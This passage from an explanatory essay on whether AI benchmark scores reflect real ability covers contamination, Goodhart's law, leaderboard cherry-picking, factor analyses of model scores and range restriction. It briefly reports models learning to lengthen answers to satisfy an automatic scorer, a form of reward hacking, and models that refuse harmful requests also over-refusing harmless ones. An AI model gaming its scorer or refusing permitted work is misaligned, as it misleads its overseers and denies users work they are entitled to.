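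*Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) compared four collections of generated problems by mixing each into the training data of a model with 3 billion parameters. Without any of them, the model scored 33.1 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. It scored 41.7 with the researchers' own collection and 39.2 with REASONING GYM, the set of generators described earlier. With the other two collections, it scored slightly lower than it did with none, at 32.5 and 31.3. On two other reasoning tests, no collection changed the score by more than about 1.6 points.

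The same researchers also trained a smaller model separately on each of 95 REASONING GYM tasks. The tasks on which the model ended with middling scores transferred best, and those it had fully mastered transferred no better than the rest. Sileo and colleagues suggest that a model can master a task by learning a narrow range of possible answers. Sudoku transferred weakly even when they accounted for the length of its examples. The evidence is thin, because the model scored 90% or more on only six tasks and the analysis is a correlation. Still, it does not support the idea that a near-perfect puzzle score is a sign of wider improvement.

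The team also checked the generators for mistakes and found serious faults in 13 of 105 REASONING GYM tasks. One scoring program gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank, so a perfect score on that task doesn't show that a model can solve it.

### Comparing designs and certifying ability

Many of these tasks were never meant as certificates. Their makers wanted to run controlled experiments, which are hard to do with real text. Nobody can take a collection of competition problems and double the number of steps in each proof while leaving everything else alone, but a generator can do this easily. Wang, Wang and colleagues used theirs to measure how much training a model needs before it gets 90% of new puzzles right. They found

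T ∝ D^γ

where T is the number of training steps and D the depth of the proof. The exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the training needed in the first case and multiplies it by six in the second. Sileo and colleagues cite earlier research in this spirit, including the first part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which used artificial languages to study how models learn structure.

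Simple tasks also make failures easier to diagnose. When the memory network failed bAbI's yes-or-no questions, Weston and colleagues traced the problem to a scoring function that couldn't relate the question, the supporting fact and the answer all at once. They changed the function, and accuracy on that task rose from 47% to 100%. They would have had much more trouble finding the cause of a failure on a real exam question, which may require vocabulary, common sense and deduction together.

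When a researcher compares two designs on a puzzle, only the difference between their scores has to carry over to real work. Even that difference may not carry over. Long Range Arena, for example, exaggerated the gap between S4 and the transformer. The researcher can check by training both designs the way developers would and testing them on real tasks.

Someone who uses the puzzle to certify a model needs the score itself to carry over, which is a much stronger requirement. The score may not carry over even within a single kind of puzzle. Wang, Wang and colleagues took the models they had trained on the longest proofs, up to 12 or 14 steps, and tested them on longer proofs in the same logic. The models did little better than guessing on proofs about three times as long as those in training.

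## Why can scores outrun ability, even on private tests?

A model can master short proofs and still guess at long ones even if nobody aimed at a particular test. But developers do aim at tests, because customers and investors read the scores. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. This was the original form of Goodhart's law, which people now usually quote as a warning about measures that become targets.

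*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. Those most relevant to benchmarks are selecting on luck, pushing a score to an extreme, and acting on the score directly. People with other aims can also trigger any of them on purpose, as a company might before a product launch.

### Luck, extremes and direct action

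Anyone who picks the highest scorers picks luck along with ability. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as M = G + noise, where G is the thing of real interest and the noise follows a normal curve. If G also follows a normal curve across models, and the noise is independent of it and averages zero, then the average ability of models with a score of m is

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_N²)

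where μ is the average score, σ_G² is the variance of ability and σ_N² is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. So for a model that scores 4 units above average, the best estimate is that its ability is only 2 units above average. Nobody has cheated, and hiding the questions makes no difference.

This matters more near a perfect score, where models' true accuracies are closer together. On the 500-question date test, a model with a true accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. If the competing models' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.44 points, half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of selection to drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. An evaluator can correct for the luck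 by shrinking the score as above, if the two variances are known, or by testing the winner again on new questions.

Extreme scores cause a different problem, because a relationship that holds for ordinary values may not hold for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limit. Errors in a benchmark's answer key have a similar effect. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. Up to 98%, a higher score is a sign of greater ability, but a model that scores 100% must have given the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it saw them in training.

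El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Even one large gap can matter. For example, if 99 models score between 60% and 80% through ability, and a mediocre one scores 100% because it has memorized the answer key, a buyer who picks the top scorer gets the mediocre one.

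The most obvious way to act directly on a score is to change it, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades, which does nothing for their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a less obvious case. If informative answers tend to be long, an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and a model trained to score well with it will write longer answers that are no better.

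Training aimed at a test usually lies somewhere between changing the grades and teaching the subject. A simple way to express this is

ΔG = λ × ΔS

where ΔS is the gain in score, ΔG is the gain in the ability the test is named for, measured in the same units, and λ is the fraction of the gain that reaches that ability. For a memorized answer key, λ is about 0. If a developer raises a model's score from 90% to 98% with a λ of ¼, the model has gained ability worth 2 points. Another developer whose training had a λ of 1 would report the same 98% for a gain of 8 points.

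A larger test would give a more precise score but no information about λ. To estimate λ, an evaluator has to compare the gain on this test with the gain on different tests of the same ability. For example, the two mathematics-trained models described earlier looked alike until researchers tested them on coding and other tasks.

### How test answers reach a model

Contamination is the cause of inflated scores that people worry about most. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how it happens. A model's training data may contain the test itself or a dataset derived from it. Developers often search their data for text that matches test items and delete it, but this misses paraphrases. Test items can also be near-duplicates of training examples without sharing any text, or come from the same source.

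Training data can contain near-duplicates of a synthetic benchmark's questions even if the questions never leak. The date test has 11,323 possible starting dates and 365 possible intervals, so its program can produce only about 4.1 million different questions. A developer who guessed the format could generate all of them in minutes and train on them without seeing the company's 500 secret questions.

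*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure contamination. The team commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, the school mathematics test whose faulty items were discussed earlier. People wrote the problems after seeing three GSM8K examples, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any on which the answers differed. After this and later checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

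A drop in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers tested for that. They showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

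Some newer models scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones from GSM8K, by about 8% in the worst case. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and in the Mistral family did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had been trained on some of those items. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorization probably wasn't the whole explanation.

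Even the models with large gaps could do some mathematics. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Having no gap doesn't prove that a model's training data were free of test problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company took special care with the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them.

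GSM1k is a good test of whether a score holds for new problems of the same kind. It can't show whether the skill extends further, because its problems closely match the old ones by design.

### Practising for the format

Developers can also raise a score without training the model on any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the test during training. Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data and choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. They don't consider this cheating, and they think it may be unavoidable.

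They examined 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions at college level. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage for the same amount of computing. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks and measured θ again. They also gave extra training to some of the older models and compared them with the older models that didn't get it.

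| Comparison | Gap on MMLU, in points | Gap on GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after extra training for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training against older ones without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further training for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

So practice on similar tasks was enough to create an advantage as large as the newer models' lead, and that lead disappeared when the models had equal practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that this lead came mainly from such practice.

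The newer models' 19-point lead may still reflect real skill at school mathematics. The extra training for GSM8K used about 600,000 mathematics examples, and the older models may have caught up by learning some mathematics that the newer ones already knew. Even so, the lead would be poor evidence that the newer models were better in general.

The lead on MMLU looks more like skill at taking tests. The researchers also tested the models on ARC Challenge (school-level questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (common sense). The standard version of both measures which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, the newer models had a large advantage. The questions hadn't changed, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.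 A secret set of multiple-choice questions would have favoured the newer models too.

### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type whatever they like, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and had to list only the version they chose on the leaderboard. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

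Reporting only the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about two standard errors too high on average. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.54 for 10 and 2.25 for 50.

To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but the researchers' point was that a company can publish the higher score and drop the other.

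The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both be right for the same setup. Arena objected that these figures depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

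Under the rule for equal entries, a gain of 11 points from 50 entries implies a standard error of about 5 points. The two copies in the experiment had standard errors of about 11 points, which would give the best of 27 equal entries a gain of about 22 points. That is enough to pass several rivals but far below 100 points.

Arena also noted that the bias fades as people cast new votes on the released model. If old and new votes count equally, the bias halves once there are as many new votes as old ones. Arena said that if a model's maker had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Rerunning a fixed private benchmark doesn't reduce the bias in this way, because a model that happens to suit a particular set of 500 questions will still suit them the next time.

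Real versions differ, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best one is good. If the true differences between 27 versions are as large as the errors, the winner will score about 2.8 standard errors above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison still found Arena's first response disappointing. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, which didn't address the cherry-picking.

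Companies can also train models on the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the leaderboard's data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions whose answers a language model marks, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so λ, as used above, was small.

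Arena answered that ArenaHard is not Chatbot Arena and involves no human votes. The researchers rely on a correlation of 98.6% between the two, but that figure comes from models that weren't trained in this way. By Goodhart's law, the correlation might not hold after such training. The experiment shows that a developer can raise ArenaHard scores, but it doesn't show how many votes the same training would win on Chatbot Arena.

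Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Arena also says that any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

### Submitting again and again

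Every score reveals a little about a hidden answer key. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who has never read them submits 500 sets of random answers. Some sets will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. If the competitor reverses every answer in the below-50% sets and then takes the majority answer to each question, the result will score about 79%. The competitor would still get only about 50% on new questions without any scores to work from.

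In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores. They observed that an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, k. They proposed announcing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. With n test items, this keeps the error to the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can multiply an ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but it multiplies this bound by only about 1.26.

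These are worst cases, and ordinary competitors inflate their scores much less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle shows teams their results on one part of the test, then ranks them at the end on another. Even among the best submissions, the two scores usually differed by less than 1% in accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 items in the first part and one whose data came from seven people.

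This should somewhat reassure a company that runs a private language benchmark, as long as the test is large and developers don't try to attack it. But both parts of a Kaggle test normally come from the same source, so similar scores on the two parts show that teams hadn't fitted their systems to particular items, but not what the items measure.

Hardt, a co-author of both competition studies and of the one on training for the test task, takes a fairly positive view of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that anyone who accepts that AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, since competition on them has been the main way the field advances. That seems right, and it means that λ has often been well above zero, but a buyer can't infer from this what λ was for the model on offer.

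### What outsiders can't check

It can be difficult to find out who has seen a test. One example is FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems announced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss them by email. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed it had scored 25%. A post on LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's support.

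Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Replying to the LessWrong post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and called this a mistake. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine, but Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

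Several commenters on the post thought a promise not to train on the problems missed the main worry. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score, without putting any test item in the training data.

Epoch later published a check of this kind for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On the hardest tier, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Epoch had held back only 53 solutions in the main set, so the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 15 points either way. The check could easily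 have missed a modest advantage from access.

Outsiders can't check the quality of hidden items either. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Experts had written and vetted these problems, yet the errors lasted a year and a half. Thousands of people can read a public test and report its mistakes, but only 12 FrontierMath problems are public.

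In this case the errors had made models look worse than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier.

A hidden problem can also be easier than its author thinks. GPT-5.4 solved one that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch noticed and reported this, but with an in-house benchmark, the developer may be the only one who can check how a model reached its answer. The developer also chooses the harness, decides how many versions to try, and can leave a bad result unpublished.

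Test owners can let outsiders check some of this without giving away the test. They can publish sample items, state who has seen which questions, and report how many versions of a model they ran. They can also release the whole test once it is no longer useful, as Zhang and colleagues promised to do with GSM1k. Until then, testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's servers, so Zhang and colleagues kept a few extra problems in reserve in case the others leaked.

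Secrecy protects a benchmark against leaked answers but doesn't affect its validity. If the company with the date test could prove that nobody outside had seen its 500 questions, memorized answers couldn't explain the 99%. But a model with the leap-year mistake described earlier would still pass, and a customer who can't see the questions would have no way to find that out.

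## If good scores go together, does one near-perfect score show general ability?

The leap-year mistake would matter less if models that did well on the date test usually did well on everything else. A buyer could then use the date test as a quick measure of a model's general ability, even if its questions left things out. There is good evidence that scores do go together this way.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. People with large vocabularies tend to have better memories and do better on spatial puzzles. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for this pattern in language models. They took results from a public website in March 2024 and removed near-copies of models, which left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All 66 pairs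 of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. For people, the average is usually between 0.45 and 0.50.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce such a set of correlations. In the simplest version, each model i has one hidden number g, and its score x on test j is

x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

Scores and g are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading λ_j is how strongly test j depends on g, and e_ij covers everything else, including luck and skills specific to that test. If the e_ij terms are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. Researchers use a computer to find the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. If one hidden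 number accounts for much of the shared variation, they call it a general factor.

Ilić and Gignac found a general factor (g) that accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in studies of people. The tests' loadings, which are their correlations with g, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. If a test has a loading of 0.9 and a model scores two standard deviations above average on it, the best estimate of the model's g is 1.8 standard deviations above average, give or take about 0.44. We can therefore learn a lot about a model's general standing from one test, which is the best reason to take a high score seriously.

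The general factor alone didn't fit the scores acceptably, so the researchers had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading, as well as links between three pairs of similar tests. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice questions described earlier, and none tested spatial ability. The researchers accept that this narrow selection may have made the general factor look stronger. They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned.

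### One scale for 179 models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put models and benchmarks on a single scale. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They fitted the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the item curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of one item. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that link their tests. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

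The scale predicts some results outside the data used to build it. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Capability on the common scale predicted the logarithm of this horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that figure is based on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, which means their predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon. These results are good evidence that a combined score measures something real, and a reason to be cautious about relying on one benchmark.

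Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, though they accept that this isn't strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better than that number predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

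Their formula also explains why a near-perfect score is a poor way to place a model on the scale. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a score of 98% corresponds to a capability of 3.89 and 99% to 4.60. That one-point difference, about 13 of the test's 1,267 questions, covers two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Going from 99% to 99.9% covers more than twice the full distance. A few mistakes in the answer key could therefore move a model a long way on the scale. The jumps are smaller on benchmarks with steeper slopes, but they still grow as scores approach 100%.

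### Is the general factor just size or age?

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, the taller pupils know more words and run faster. A factor analysis of height, vocabulary and running speed would find a strong general factor that mostly reflects age. Language models could produce a similar result because newer models tend to be larger and to have more training of every kind. Their scores in coding and history may therefore rise together even if the two skills are largely unrelated.

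In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. One general factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the sets shared. This factor was related to the number of parameters in a model (R² = 0.474), although the analysis that produced it did not use model size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale.

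The results don't fully support this. Size leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained, and a correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people. A larger model may also really be better at many things, in which case size is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the scores.

Kearns also built a model of the scores that included size, and the dominant factor then split into three, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. A version that left size out and only converted the scores to correct for their S-shaped relationship with ability produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size. Kearns's model predicted scores on puzzle sets that weren't used to fit it with a lower average error than a rival method, but the improvement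 wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one set.

Zhu (2026) ran a similar analysis on recent models in *One Capability or Many?*. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, where 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval, which uses professional tasks. Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead.

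Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the common variance and was closely related to release date (R² = 0.505). After Zhu adjusted for date, that factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points before the analysis and reported the narrow miss as a failure. When Zhu included only one entry per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

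The 74.5% figure also depends on using three factors. Zhu set a rule in advance for choosing the number of factors, and it supported only one. A single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

As Zhu points out, the part of the scores that follows release date includes real progress, so it helps a buyer compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. It can't help a buyer choose among models released in the same month, because they all share it.

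### Two tests with different answers

Zhu also tested in two ways whether the four work-related benchmarks measure something that the others don't. A structural test checked whether they form a separate factor, and they did not. To count as a second factor, a pattern had to account for more than 1.57 benchmarks' worth of variance, the amount that can appear in random data of the same size. The largest pattern after the first factor accounted for only 0.91.

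For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the work-related scores. Three factors explained 81%, a small gain that was unlikely to be due to chance. A single number therefore leaves out some useful information, even though the structural test found only one dimension. With 96 configurations, a pattern can be too weak to count as a factor and still slightly improve a prediction.

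Using three factors made the work-related benchmarks easier to predict, but it did the same for the other eight benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence of a special skill at paid work. The predictors for each work-related benchmark also included the other three work-related benchmarks. The gain disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data worse overall.

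The 77% is still impressive and supports the idea of general ability. But it came from an average of eleven benchmarks, and release date and scale alone explained 46%. Both of Zhu's tests also relate benchmark scores only to other benchmark scores on the leaderboard. Neither checks whether high-scoring models do paid work well.

### Do the names of tests mean anything?

If most tests measure the same general factor, a test called "reasoning" may not measure reasoning in particular. Psychologists check this by looking for convergent validity (tests of the same quality agree) and discriminant validity (tests of different qualities agree less). A date test with both kinds of validity would rank models much as other date tests do, and less as a spelling test does.

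*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* made these comparisons for 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. It sorted 17 into four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 into seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. It then dropped four benchmarks because they were saturated and four because their scores depended too much on the answer format.

A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Of the labeled capabilities, only summarization gave a distinct ranking. The researchers also predicted hidden answers to individual questions, giving each model either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks but by only 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, on a scale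 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separating reasoning from knowledge was therefore no more useful than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

The lowest correlation Ilić and Gignac found, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, while US history and health had a correlation of 0.95. The mathematics sets were short, so luck affected them more, but correcting for their published reliability only raises the correlation to about 0.44.

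This supports the idea of a general factor but weakens the usual reading of a score. A model's 99% on a reasoning test may be evidence that it is good at many kinds of tests, but it is not much evidence that the model is especially good at reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't remove the general factor before comparing the labels, so they could have missed smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge.

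Rankings on safety benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of bias or refusal tests were even negatively correlated. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. So although good scores go together across capability tests, a buyer can't assume that they extend to safety. The researchers caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several things.

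At least one safety test, the bias benchmark BBQ, seems to measure a capability instead. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

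A comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks also found that using the same scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. Part of what looks like general ability may therefore be skill with a common format. Eleven of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were multiple-choice.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

Image recognition provides some of the best evidence that results on one test carry over to another. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the ImageNet study mentioned near the start, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) also built a new test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The best model on the old test still ranked first on the new one, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which means its error rate nearly tripled.

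The models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test, and their ranking hardly changed, as with ImageNet. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder, and they almost exactly recovered the old ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest new pictures.

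Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much bigger change in *ImageNot*. They matched ImageNet's scale and number of classes but made everything else as different as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. People had carefully checked ImageNet's pictures, while a program chose ImageNot's from the web using only the text of nearby captions. The researchers trained well-known model designs (six, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka) from scratch on the new pictures, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

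Machine-learning researchers had published these test sets and reused them for years, although statisticians recommend keeping a test set locked away. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He concludes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks' main contribution to science is rankings, not scores.

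This strongly supports using a benchmark to choose between designs. It gives weaker support for conclusions about a finished model, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new data. A network trained only on ImageNet might do very badly on ImageNot's classes. Both experiments also covered only one kind of task, naming what is in a picture.

Hardt doesn't expect the same stability from language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks. Adding weak models to some of these rankings can change the order of the top models. A worse model can also rank above a better one if it had more practice for the test, as described earlier.

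### One model trained for one test

A correlation between test scores describes a group of models trained in the usual ways, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically for one test. Suppose a developer takes an average model and trains it on date questions until its date score is two standard deviations above average. If date and coding scores had a correlation of 0.79, we would expect the model's coding score to be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. But the training may not have improved its coding at all.

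No one could tell from the high correlation that this model was an exception. If 95 other models had a correlation of exactly 0.79 and the specially trained one joined them, the correlation would only fall to about 0.77. Developers choose which scores to work on, so Goodhart's law can make one model depart from the group's pattern. This happened with the fine-tuned model described earlier, which gained 22 points in mathematics and lost about 25 on simple tasks.

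Other scores can help expose such a model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, its date score would be much higher than its other results predict. This gap would show that the date score was a poor guide to the model's other scores. It wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, since Claude's coding scores also stand out and may reflect a real strength.

An average is also harder to inflate than a single score. Raising one of twelve scores by two standard deviations raises their average by only a sixth of a standard deviation. A developer could still train a model for all twelve tests, so an average is safer when it includes tests that developers didn't expect.

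### Models bunched at the top

Even among models that nobody has tuned to a test, the correlation weakens when their scores are close together. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among all models and k is the spread of scores in a smaller group, as a fraction of the spread among all models, the correlation in the smaller group is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The table applies this to the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data.

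| Spread of scores in the group, compared with all models | Correlation with another benchmark | Share of the variation in the other benchmark that the score explains |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.79 | 62% |
| One half | 0.54 | 29% |
| One fifth | 0.25 | 6% |
| One tenth | 0.13 | 2% |

If scores on two benchmarks usually have a correlation of 0.79, it falls to about 0.25 among models whose scores on one benchmark vary only a fifth as much as usual. These models' scores on the other benchmark still vary about 63% as much as usual, but their scores on the first no longer give much idea of which models do better on the other.

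These figures are approximate because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere, and Zhu's 0.79 is an average of rank correlations. Near the ceiling, one point of accuracy may represent more ability than lower down, which would make the real correlation higher than the formula suggests, but luck also accounts for more of the differences between scores there, which would make it lower.

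Real results show the same problem. Recht and colleagues' ImageNet ranking was stable overall, but the top model, which had scored 82.9% on the original pictures, fell to third on the new ones, and the fourth, which had scored 82.5%, rose to first. Five of the six long-context models compared earlier had perfect needle scores, so those scores could not predict the models' very different averages on the HELMET tasks.

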